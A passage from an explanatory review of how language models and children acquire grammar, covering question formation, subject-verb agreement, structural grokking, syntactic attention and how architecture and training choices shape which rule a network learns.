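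A learner with a low k is strongly affected by whatever it happens to meet first. "Give" and "sell" soon look different because their first few examples were different. A cautious learner changes little until many examples point the same way, and the patterns that verbs share then show up first:

| k | Classes separate first | Single verbs differ first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% of simulations | 98% |
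| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

In the remaining simulations, the two events happened at the same time or at least one never happened. Where the order reverses depends on the made-up vocabulary and on how common each verb is, so these values of k can't be applied to GPT-2. But the simulations show that the order reflects how strongly a learner reacts to single examples. A child who learns a new word after hearing it once reacts strongly, so she might look like an exemplar learner on this test even if she also had general categories.

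GPT-2 is probably on the cautious side. Each training step changes its weights only a little, and it uses the same weights for every verb. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite separate evidence that transformers balance what they have observed about a word against the average for similar words. This averaging is a form of generalization that their simulated learners lack. They argue, however, that it doesn't require the model to represent the class separately from its members, because knowing how "give" behaves already includes knowing much of what it shares with "sell".

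Their objection shows that the early network may be coarse, not that GPT-2 stores examples first. A toddler who calls every four-legged animal "dog" may have no abstract idea of four-legged animals and just not tell them apart yet. Likewise, a model that predicts the same words after "give" and "sell" may have grouped the two verbs, or it may not yet have learned how they differ.

The test sentences are another reason for doubt, because a model could separate the classes without knowing anything about the particular verbs. It could just register whether a noun or a verb comes right before the preposition. Verbs like "give" usually have an object before "to", as in "gave away free burritos to the", while verbs like "go" often come directly before it. The second pair of classes has the same imbalance, as in "sprayed the table with the" and "speak with the". A fairer comparison would change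 only the verb, as in "They give to the" and "They go to the".

### How this fits with word frequency

"Abstraction first" is compatible with the finding that models begin by following word frequency and then short word sequences, because Jian and Manning's measures don't detect those early stages. A model that follows word frequency makes the same predictions after every verb, so all the divergences are zero. Every sentence in the main comparison ends in "to the", so a model using only the previous two words would also make identical predictions. Differences between verbs can appear only once the model uses words further back, so "first" in their study means first among those differences.

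Houghton and Kapatsinski checked the very start of training in another small transformer, trained on 100 million words. They put each of the same 71 verbs into the sentence "They ... to the". At the first checkpoint, the model's predictions were still close to random, and verbs from different classes were no further apart than verbs from the same class.

Together, these findings suggest that a model's predictions become more specific over training. At first they are nearly the same after every verb, then they differ between groups of verbs, and later between single verbs. Word frequency is an average over all contexts, so going from word frequency to broad groups of verbs is also a step towards more specific predictions. Neither finding shows whether the model has formed a category that it can apply to new cases.

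Changing the training text would test that more directly. Researchers could remove every sentence in which "sell" occurs with "to" and train a model on the rest. At each checkpoint, they could compare the model's predictions after "They sell to the" with those after "They give to the" and "They go to the". A model that learned each verb separately would have no basis for predicting a customer rather than a place after "They sell to the". If the model predicted a customer anyway, it would have generalized from similar verbs, and the checkpoints would show whether it could do so before it had learned how "give" differs from similar verbs.

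## When a shortcut and a grammatical rule both fit, which one is learned?

In most English sentences, the verb agrees with both its subject and the nearest noun before it, so ordinary text supports the shortcut "agree with the nearest noun" almost as well as the rule "agree with the subject." To find out which one a learner has acquired, researchers train it on sentences that fit both and test it on sentences where the two give different answers.

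### Two ways to form a question

The standard test uses English yes/no questions. To turn "The boy can sing" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can", "is" or "has") to the front. Two rules describe this equally well:

| Statement | Linear rule: move the first auxiliary | Hierarchical rule: move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The boy can sing. | Can the boy sing? | Can the boy sing? |
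| The boy can see the dogs that are barking. | Can the boy see the dogs that are barking? | Can the boy see the dogs that are barking? |
| The boy who is smiling can sing. | Is the boy who smiling can sing? | Can the boy who is smiling sing? |

The rules disagree only about the last statement, where the relative clause "who is smiling" puts another auxiliary before the main one.

### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

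Noam Chomsky and other linguists have long used this case to argue that children bring some knowledge of grammar to the task. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it fails to exclude most of the wrong rules.
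3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same input.
5. Children must therefore have inductive biases specific to language, which lead them to prefer the right rule over others that fit equally well.

The second step allows for some deciding examples. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1 in 1,000 sentences spoken to children decides between the two question rules. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) put the average length of sentences spoken to North American children at five words. At that length, ten million words would contain 2 million sentences, up to 2,000 of which could be deciding examples. Children might also learn indirectly, from other constructions in which a phrase like "the boy who is smiling" behaves as a unit.

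The move from the fourth step to the fifth is more open to dispute. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* cites mathematical results showing that no learner can feasibly acquire every conceivable language from limited data, so a successful learner has to restrict the possibilities it considers. This supports the need for some bias, but the bias need not be specific to language. A general preference for short descriptions would also restrict the possibilities.

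Researchers can use neural networks to test the fourth step. If a network with no built-in grammar learned the hierarchical rule from what children hear, a general-purpose learner would have done what, according to the argument, is hard to explain. If the network failed, that would not refute the fourth step, but it would not prove the fifth either, because some other general-purpose learner might succeed.

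### What children get wrong

In 1987 Crain and Nakayama had children aged three to five ask a doll questions, using prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". According to Yedetore and colleagues, the children made many errors, but these were usually compatible with the hierarchical rule. A typical error repeats the auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Children very rarely make the error that the linear rule would produce, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", though a 2008 study by Ambridge and colleagues found some errors of this kind. According to Yang and colleagues, children consistently follow the hierarchical rule from the age of about four years and seven months.

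Prompts like this one are a weak test because both auxiliaries are "is". The question starts with "is" under either rule, and the child only has to decide which "is" to leave out. Leaving out the first gives "who watching", which English speakers hardly ever use. A child could therefore get the question right just by avoiding odd word pairs, without any notion of a main clause. The typical error is ambiguous too, since copying either "is" would produce it. Yedetore and colleagues cite a study in which predictors that used only short word sequences favored the correct question for such superficial reasons. A better test uses two different auxiliaries, so the learner also has to choose which one goes at the front.

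### Networks trained on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues built such a test. They trained LSTMs and transformers, with ten runs of each, on about 8.5 million words that adults had said to children in CHILDES. The models predicted new child-directed speech better than a 5-gram model did, and most runs did well on most of Zorro's grammar tests.

The researchers then generated statements with a relative clause on the subject and made six questions from each. Either auxiliary could go to the front, and the question could omit the first auxiliary, the main one or neither from its original place. They recorded which of the six each model found most probable. With "The boy who is smiling can sing" as the example, the results were:

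| Question | LSTMs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the boy who is smiling sing? (hierarchical rule) | 12% | 6% |
| Is the boy who smiling can sing? (linear rule) | 1% | 1% |
| Is the boy who is smiling sing? | 39% | 31% |
| Is the boy who is smiling can sing? | 20% | 25% |
| Can the boy who is smiling can sing? | 14% | 21% |
| Can the boy who smiling can sing? | 14% | 16% |

The models had not learned the hierarchical rule, but they hardly ever chose the question the linear rule produces either. The question they chose most often differs from the correct one only in its first word. They may have learned that the auxiliary at the front should match the next verb, as "is" matches "smiling". That works in short questions like "Is the boy smiling?", where the next verb is the main verb.

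In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs based on real questions to children. The models chose the right first word almost every time on ordinary new examples. When the subject contained a relative clause, their first word matched the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. For some pairs of auxiliaries, though, the models usually put the same one at the front wherever it stood in the statement.

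Yedetore and colleagues conclude that learning grammar from text alone, the way people learn it from their input, requires stronger biases than these networks have. They lean towards the view that the bias has to be hierarchical, because LSTMs and transformers were the best general-purpose learners of text available, but they acknowledge that a different general-purpose learner might succeed. Their models also received slightly fewer words than the 10 to 33 million a three-year-old has heard, and had no access to intonation, visual information or meaning.

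More text of the same kind doesn't seem to be enough. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words of transcribed speech, subtitles, stories and simple articles, and then had them choose between the hierarchical and the linear question. Guessing would score 50%:

| Learner | Training text | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 million words | 55.0% |
| Transformer | 100 million words | 51.9% |
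| 5-gram model | 100 million words | 57.5% |
| GPT-2 | 40 gigabytes of web text | 78.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored above 90%, so transformers can learn to make this choice, given far more text and a larger network.

Yang and colleagues also removed all the deciding examples from the training text. The transformers still scored 55.7% after 10 million words, reliably above chance, and the researchers take this as evidence that models can learn hierarchical regularities indirectly. That interpretation is doubtful for questions, because a 5-gram model, which can't represent clauses, scored 60.7% after training on the same filtered text.

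### A late change of rule

Researchers can study how a network comes to follow one rule or the other by training it on a small artificial language, where they control every sentence. In the usual version, the model is trained on 100,000 examples. Half of them turn a statement into a question, and none of these has a relative clause on the subject. In the other half, the model only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements do have such a clause. The training data therefore includes sentences like "The boy who is smiling can sing" but never the questions formed from them. When tested on those questions, a model scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule.

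Early results, such as those in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), suggested that transformers learn the shortcut. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They had stopped when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence no longer improved, but at that point the average score on questions that distinguish the rule from the shortcut was still below 40%. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps. On tasks where earlier work had reported scores below 20%, the average rose to about 80%, and several runs came close to 100%. They call this structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for generalization that appears long after a network has mastered its training examples.

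Whether a model learns the hierarchical rule depends on the training task as well as the length of training. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that the task made a large difference even when all the models trained for equally long. Models trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question usually acquired the hierarchical rule, while those trained to produce only the question usually didn't.

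Ahuja and colleagues also examined the network during the change by switching off selected attention heads, the separate components that carry out attention, and leaving all the other weights alone. By about step 6,000, they could find a set of heads that followed the linear rule perfectly. By about step 9,000, they could find another that followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, although the whole model still scored only 5% on the deciding questions. They could still find both sets for most of the remaining training, even as the model's answers moved towards the hierarchical rule.

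The method failed on networks with random weights, which suggests that it didn't create these rules by selecting heads that happened to give the desired answers. When the researchers added training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the linear rule. The shortcut seems to have developed only because it worked on every question in the original training text. In these models, the late change looks more like a shift in the balance between two rules that the network had contained for some time than the discovery of a new one.

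### Why identical runs can end with different rules

Averages over several runs can hide what each run does. A score of 80% could mean that every run gets four questions in five right, or that four runs in five have learned the rule and the other has learned the shortcut. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 models on each version of their text, with only the random seed differing. To see whether a run settled, they measured the average change in its score from one checkpoint to the next:

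instability = average of |score at this checkpoint − score at the previous checkpoint|

Instability is about 0.7 percentage points for a run that climbs once from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints, and 100 percentage points for a run that flips between the two rules at every checkpoint.

All the models answered perfectly on the kinds of sentence they had seen in training. On questions where the rule and the shortcut give different answers, the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy, while the others kept switching between the two. With some mixtures of training text, the random seed alone determined whether a stable run ended up following the rule or the shortcut.

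The likelihood of each outcome depended on the training text, and most of all on centre embedding, where a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The boy who is smiling can sing". None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule when the statements to be copied contained no centre embedding, but most learned it when every statement did. The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than 5 structures, models memorized them and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, models were unstable, and with 50 or more, they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

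Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to this competition. When some training sentences favour the shortcut and others favour the rule, a model's behaviour can fluctuate for a long time before it stabilises. Without this conflict, the model learns one or the other straight away. Their finding may help explain the failures on child-directed speech, since five-word sentences leave little room for a clause inside the subject. Transformers trained on Wikipedia, which has much longer sentences, did slightly better on Yang and colleagues' question test, at 59% to 61%. But this is weak support, because 5-gram models trained on the same text reached 58%.

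These artificial languages have only a few dozen words and are tidier than real text. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested agreement with sentences from Wikipedia. They removed sentences that could distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun, such as those with another noun between subject and verb. A GPT-2 model trained on two batches of the remaining English, the first containing 50 million tokens, scored 56.0% on their main agreement test. When half of the first batch consisted of sentences of the kind removed earlier, the model scored 61.5% after the second batch.

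The model had therefore kept only a little of what it learned from the deciding sentences. Even this small benefit disappeared when the researchers gave every word a new token in the second batch, although both batches were in English. A general preference for hierarchical rules should have survived the change of tokens, so the model had probably learned something tied to particular words.

### A sudden start to syntactic attention

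To follow a hierarchical rule, a network has to connect words that belong together grammatically, even when other words separate them. In "The teacher reads long books", for example, "books" is the object of "reads", and "long" describes "books". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) measured when BERT begins to connect such words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialize in one grammatical relation, and they scored how often these heads attended most strongly to the grammatically correct partner.

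In all three runs, the score rose sharply over a short period and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP began to climb steeply soon afterwards. Both changes happened within a stretch of 20,000 to 30,000 steps in which the loss also dropped sharply, and they were still abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures.

To test whether the attention caused the improvement in grammar, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

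new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalizes this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the models compared as follows:

| Syntactic attention during training | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

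Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but "helpful" would be a safer word, since the penalized models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty may also harm the models in ways that have little to do with grammar. A word's grammatical partners are often the best clues to which word it is, so a model that can't attend to them loses more than grammatical information.

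The last row suggests that syntactic attention competes with another way of predicting words, which benefits from a head start. The gain was small and faded with more training, but a longer penalty did lasting damage. The penalized models began to rely on the alternative at about step 6,000, and if the researchers lifted the penalty after that, syntactic attention never jumped. As in the question experiments, what a network learned early affected what it could learn later.

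### Which rule is simpler?

Researchers often explain such results by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before, or instead of, complex ones. This explains nothing unless they define "simple". "Move the first auxiliary" looks simpler than "move the main clause's auxiliary" because it doesn't mention clauses. But a language model has to predict whole sentences, and a description of all the sentences may be shorter if it uses phrases and clauses.

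Ahuja and colleagues made this idea precise for subject-verb agreement. They wrote several small grammars and scored each one on how simple it was and how well it fitted the training sentences:

log P(grammar | sentences) = log P(grammar) + log P(sentences | grammar) + constant

The first term on the right measures simplicity. It falls as a grammar needs more symbols and more rules. The second measures fit. A grammar that allows any word anywhere is very simple but fits badly, because it spreads its probability over countless sentences that never occur. A list of every sentence pattern fits perfectly but is long. The table gives the scores for training text with 12 or 120 sentence patterns, and values closer to zero are better:

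| Grammar | 12 patterns: simplicity | Fit | Total | 120 patterns: simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −169 | −34 | −203 | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear (nearest noun) | −190 | −30 | −220 | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| List of patterns | −281 | −30 | −311 | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| Any word class anywhere | −51 | −121 | −172 | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar has the best total. It needs 38 rules where the linear grammar needs 63, because it can describe a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object. With only 12 patterns, this saving matters less, and the grammar that allows anything has the best total. The behavior of transformers was consistent with these totals. Those trained on 120 patterns made the verb agree with its subject almost every time, while those trained on 12 showed no preference for either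 rule.

Two training texts are little evidence for a general law, and a short grammar isn't necessarily easy for a network to learn. In the same researchers' question experiments, the linear set of heads appeared about 3,000 steps before the hierarchical one, so the linear rule was simpler if "simple" means "quick to learn". Chen and colleagues use a third measure of simplicity, the number of independent dimensions needed to describe the network's internal activity. This number fell steeply just before syntactic attention appeared, so they treat attention to grammar as the simple strategy. Simplicity bias can therefore predict either rule, depending on how simplicity is measured.

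### Shortcuts in people

People use shortcuts too. In most English sentences the first noun names whoever performs the action, and young children often interpret passives as if they followed this pattern. They may take "The girl was pushed by the boy" to mean that the girl pushed the boy. Bever described this strategy in 1970. Children do better when only one reading makes sense, as in "The cookie was eaten by the girl".

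Adults who know the rule for agreement still sometimes break it. In 1991 Bock and Miller had adults complete sentence beginnings such as "The key to the cabinets", and some continued with "are". The opposite error, a singular verb after "The keys to the cabinet", was much rarer. The adults followed the rule most of the time, so an occasional error near a misleading noun doesn't show that a learner, human or model, lacks the rule. The frequency of the error is more informative. Evanson and colleagues' small models did no better than chance on the harder test structures when the nearest noun was misleading.

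| Error | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with a misleading nearby noun | Adults, occasionally | Small models, about half the time or more in harder structures |
| "Can the boy who is smiling can sing?" | A typical error of young children | 14% to 21% of choices in Yedetore and colleagues' test |
| "Is the boy who is smiling sing?" | Very rare | The most common choice in that test |
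| First noun of a passive taken as the one who acts | Common in young children | Not covered by these tests, which don't ask who did what |

Models also share children's difficulty with relative clauses like "the cat that the lady feeds". Yang and colleagues' transformers scored close to chance on questions like "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", even after training on 100 million words.

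The inconsistency between runs seems unique to models. Children form these questions in the same way even though they hear different sentences at home, but Qin and colleagues' networks could learn opposite rules from the same text. The comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because their training questions never included a deciding example and children probably hear a few. Ahuja and colleagues' models reliably learned the hierarchical rule when about 9% of their training examples (10,000 of 110,000) were deciding ones, which is at least 90 times the share estimated for speech to children.

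## What does changing the architecture change?

Early in training, architecture makes little difference to which words a model predicts. Michaelov and colleagues found that the predictions of transformers, Mamba and RWKV on ordinary web sentences all follow word frequency first, then longer contexts, in the same order. Architectures are more likely to differ when the training text fits several rules that give different results on the test sentences, such as rules for turning "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question. The rule a model follows then depends on its inductive bias.

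### Recurrent networks and trees

In the classic comparison, which predates most work on transformers and grammar, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*) trained more than 3,500 small networks on two tasks, turning statements into questions and putting past-tense sentences into the present. In the second task, the verb in "The key by the cabinets fell" becomes "falls" if it agrees with its subject (the hierarchical rule) and "fall" if it agrees with the nearest noun (the linear rule). The training examples for both tasks fitted a linear rule and a hierarchical rule equally well. A network might prefer the hierarchical rule on one task by accident, but a general bias towards such rules should show up on both.

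Each network had an encoder, which read the sentence, and a decoder, which produced the new one. McCoy and colleagues varied the recurrent unit, which updates the network's memory after each word. They used LSTMs; gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler; and simple recurrent networks (SRNs), which have no gates. Some decoders also had attention, either location-based, which selects positions in the sentence without using their content, or content-based, which does use it.

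The networks made many irrelevant slips, so the researchers scored only the first word of each question. The table gives the share of deciding questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires. Each figure is the median of 100 networks:

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
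| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

LSTMs and GRUs usually perform about equally well in practice, yet with location-based attention they favoured opposite rules. One cause seems to be that a GRU keeps every value in its memory between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory can grow without limit. This helps an LSTM count words, and a network that counts can easily learn a rule such as "move the first auxiliary". When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. Scores also varied with the random seed, from 17% to 90% for the SRN with content-based attention.

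None of these networks had a general hierarchical bias. All those that learned the tense task made the verb agree with the nearest noun, and none scored above 4% on the sentences where this rule and the hierarchical rule give different answers.

Only a tree-structured network followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Its encoder follows a tree diagram of the sentence, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger ones, rather than reading the words in order. Its decoder works in the opposite direction, from the whole sentence down to the words. This design didn't force the network to learn hierarchical rules, since it learned the linear ones just as well when the training examples clearly supported them.

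The researchers had given this network the correct diagram for every sentence, so it had information that the others lacked. They ran two more experiments to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the information:

| Network | Phrase structure supplied | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | None | 1% | 4% |
| GRU | Correct, as brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured | Wrong: every tree branches to the right | 5% | 7% |
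| Tree-structured | Correct | 99% | 94% |

The network needed both the tree design and the correct trees. Another design, the ordered-neurons LSTM, is meant to develop a tree-like memory by itself, but it scored 5% on both tasks.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that learning grammar as people do may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text. Children don't receive tree diagrams of the sentences they hear, though. The researchers suggest that children might use intonation or meaning to work out where phrases begin and end, but the experiment doesn't show how a learner could find the trees.

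### Other routes to the hierarchical rule

Later work showed that a network can learn the hierarchical rule without trees. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) found that transformers learned it on tasks of this kind after first training on a large amount of ordinary text, possibly far more than a person ever encounters. Murty and colleagues got transformers to learn the rule by training them much longer, and Ahuja and colleagues did so by training them to predict every word of the statement and the question.

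McCoy and colleagues trained their networks to produce only the output sentence, and stopped soon after results on familiar sentences levelled off. Either choice could have contributed to the failures, so the architecture may not be the whole explanation. However, the later experiments used transformers, and recurrent networks might respond differently.

We now have better evidence that changing the architecture can help. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) added a stack to transformers, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. For example, a network could store "the boy" when "who is smiling" begins and retrieve it when the clause ends.

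These networks generalized hierarchically after training on sentences alone. Transformers did best with a nondeterministic stack, which can track several possible groupings of the words at once. This result is better evidence about architecture than the tree experiment, because the networks with stacks received no more information about phrases than ordinary networks do. It suggests that a learner may need only a memory suited to nesting to find the phrases itself.

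### Depth and simpler text

In a transformer, the number of layers seems to matter more than their width. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) took models from the T5 family, which learn by restoring removed stretches of text, and trained them further on 100,000 artificial examples of forming either questions or passives. The examples again fitted two rules. For passives, the shortcut was to move the second noun to the front, which turns "The teacher near the ducks praised the singer" into "The ducks were praised".

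The first set of models all trained on the same 34 billion words of web text, and most were variants of one model with a single component changed. Mueller and Linzen plotted the share of exactly correct questions against the number of weights, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 when the added weights came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider feed-forward layers, and 0.13 when they came from longer word vectors. A shallow, wide model had more weights than a deep, narrow one, but did no better on questions and worse on passives. Mueller and Linzen suggest, but did not test, that each layer may combine phrases built by the layer below, so that a deeper network can represent deeper trees.

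They also trained models from scratch on much smaller collections of text. This table shows how often the question began with the correct auxiliary:

| Layers in encoder and in decoder | 5 million words of speech to children | 10 million words of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Adding layers stopped helping after about eight. The training text made at least as much difference, since a two-layer model trained on speech to children did as well as a 16-layer model trained on twice as many words of Wikipedia. To get most questions right, eight-layer models needed about 100 million words of web text or Simple Wikipedia, but a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen ran the first stage of training only once for each configuration, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

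These results look much better than those of Yedetore and colleagues, whose models trained on speech to children and rarely chose the correct question. Scoring explains part of the difference. Judged by the first word alone, their LSTMs would have been right 40% of the time and their transformers 43%. But the models still favoured the linear rule in their second experiment, which was scored on the first word. Mueller and Linzen's models also learned from a different task, filling gaps in text with words on both sides, and then trained on about nine times as many examples of questions and statements, a kind of practice no child gets.

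### Networks that find their own trees

A tree-structured model would be more realistic if it could discover phrases from plain text. The Tree Transformer (2019) is designed to do this by restricting attention to words in the same phrase. The model predicts which neighbouring words belong together, and the phrases grow from layer to layer until they cover the sentence.

Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained a Tree Transformer the size of BERT on 51 million tokens and examined its trees. In sentences like "The dogs run", the model grouped "the" with "dogs" 93% of the time, as most linguists would. But when there was an adjective, as in "The red dogs run", it grouped "the" with "red" first, instead of "red" with "dogs", 82% of the time. It kept a relative clause together as one phrase only 5% of the time. Ginn suspects that the model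 simply tended to join the first two words of a sentence.

The trees also brought little benefit on a test of agreement errors. Ginn trained models on 2,400 sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun called for the same verb form, and tested them on sentences where they didn't. In the table, 100 is a perfect score. The figures for familiar sentences come from models trained on an unrestricted sample:

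| Model | Familiar kinds of sentence | Subject and nearest noun conflict | Conflict in deeply nested sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no earlier training | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Tree Transformer, no earlier training | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, trained on general text first | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree Transformer, trained on general text first | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

A model that always used the nearest noun would have scored zero in the middle column, so even the poor-looking scores there show that all four models had learned something closer to the real rule. The tree design still made hardly any difference.

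This result is evidence against one design rather than against trees in general. The Tree Transformer only weakly favored joining some words over others, and from the fourth layer up it worked almost exactly like an ordinary transformer. The experiment can't show how much a model would gain from good trees, because the Tree Transformer never produced them.

Other attempts have had similar trouble. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* describes one earlier design that ended up producing trivial trees and another whose trees varied greatly between training runs. More recently, *What's in a Tree?* (2026) introduced tree-grams, which build a sentence by repeatedly merging neighbouring units. They predicted text better than long-context n-gram models, but not as well as deep transformers.

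### How much text at a time?

Mamba and transformers handle earlier words differently, so they might learn best from passages of different lengths. Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, trained Mamba and OPT, a transformer, on the same 100 million words, with ten passes over the text. They cut the text into sequences of between 64 and 8,192 tokens and tried two learning-rate settings at each length. These were the best results:

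| Test | OPT: best length | OPT: score | Mamba: best length | Mamba: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 64 | 75.4% | 2,048 | 71.6% |
| Further grammar pairs (BLiMP Supplement) | 64 | 67.6% | 64 | 63.2% |
| Keeping track of things in a story | 8,192 | 40.4% | 128 | 38.7% |
| Forming words, as in "available" to "availability" | 4,096 | 90.0% | 128 | 70.5% |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 2,048 | 52.4% | 512 | 52.5% |

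The transformer, OPT, did best on grammar with short sequences, and on story tracking and word formation with long ones. Mamba generally did best with short or medium sequences. Salhan and colleagues had expected it to do best with long ones, because it processes them with less computation than a transformer does. OPT predicted human reading best with sequences of 8,192 tokens, and Mamba with sequences of 64.

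These differences are hard to attribute to sequence length itself, because the number of updates changed with it. Every update used 64 sequences, so a model trained on 64-token sequences received about 400,000 updates, and one trained on 8,192-token sequences only about 3,100. The transformer's BLiMP score fell from 75% to 56% between those lengths, perhaps mainly because it received so few updates at the longer one. Salhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate length from batch size or fully tune the learning rate.

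The learning rate also affected the comparison between designs. At 4,096 tokens, Mamba beat OPT on BLiMP by 13 percentage points when the learning rate increased with sequence length, but by less than one point when it didn't. The 90% for word formation is doubtful too, because the same model scored only 56% on BLiMP, and its word formation score was 66% under the other learning-rate setting.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

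A difference between two models shows the effect of architecture only if the rest of the training is the same. Few studies achieve this fully:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Not held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelov and colleagues: transformer, Mamba, RWKV | Task, tokenizer, text and its order | Size, slightly (130 to 169 million weights) |
| McCoy and colleagues: recurrent and tree-structured networks | Task, vocabulary, kinds of training sentence | Only the tree-structured networks and one GRU received correct phrase structure |
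| Mueller and Linzen: deep and wide transformers | Task, amount and source of text | Number of weights, which changes with each component |
| Ginn: BERT and Tree Transformer | Basic design, agreement examples | Earlier training: 51 million tokens for the tree model, billions of words for BERT |
| Salhan and colleagues: OPT and Mamba | Text, number of passes, task | Number of layers (12 and 32); updates and learning rate across lengths |

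The effects of the training task are especially easy to mistake for effects of architecture. In Chang and Bergen's study of word learning, GPT-2 and BERT differed in how word class affected learning, but the two LSTMs differed from each other too. The differences depended on whether a model could use the words after the one it was predicting, not on whether it was a transformer. The tokenizer can also change the result, as it did when Haga and colleagues tested past-tense forms such as "writed".

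### A memory that grows

None of these architectures changes during training, whereas a child's brain matures. In her 1990 "less is more" hypothesis, Newport proposed that a small working memory helps young children because it makes them concentrate on short pieces of language and find the basic patterns in them.

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, built a version of this idea into a small GPT-2 model. They subtracted a penalty from the attention that each word pays to earlier ones:

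attention score = match between the two words − m × distance between them

The larger m is, the more the model concentrates on nearby words. The researchers started with m at 1 and multiplied it by 0.6 after each of ten passes through the text. If two earlier words match equally well and one is five tokens further back, the penalty has this effect:

| Pass | m | Weight of the more distant word, relative to the nearer one |
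|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 34% |
| 7 | 0.05 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 95% |

The model therefore begins with a very short memory, which grows quickly and then levels off. Mita and colleagues trained it on 5 million words of speech to children and, separately, on 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They compared it with four alternatives on Zorro, using three random seeds for each of the main models:

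| Memory during training | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No added limit | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Grows at a constant rate | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Grows quickly, then levels off | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinks | 56.5% | 52.9% |

A growing memory helped with both kinds of text, but the exact shape of the growth hardly mattered. The gain was uneven. On speech to children, accuracy rose from 71% to 95% on pronoun case and from 54% to 85% on words like "any" and "ever", but fell from 73% to 43% on ellipsis, as in "Mark fixed one worn canal, and Roger fixed more". Accuracy on subject-verb agreement stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, under every schedule.

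After training on speech to children, the control model with the shrinking memory scored almost the same as the unlimited model in every category. This is strange because, by the last pass, it should have been using little besides the nearest words. Mita and colleagues take the difference between growing and shrinking memory as support for "less is more", but we would expect such a severe limit to affect the scores by itself.

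The experiment also doesn't show a critical period in the usual sense, an age after which learning becomes harder, because none of the models started learning late.

### Is late learning harder for a model?

People who start a second language after childhood usually become less proficient than those who start early. Adults who move away also rarely lose their first language, though children can. One study found that Koreans adopted by French families, some as late as age eight, no longer recognized Korean. These age differences might arise because the brain matures, or because learning a first language makes the brain's connections harder to change.

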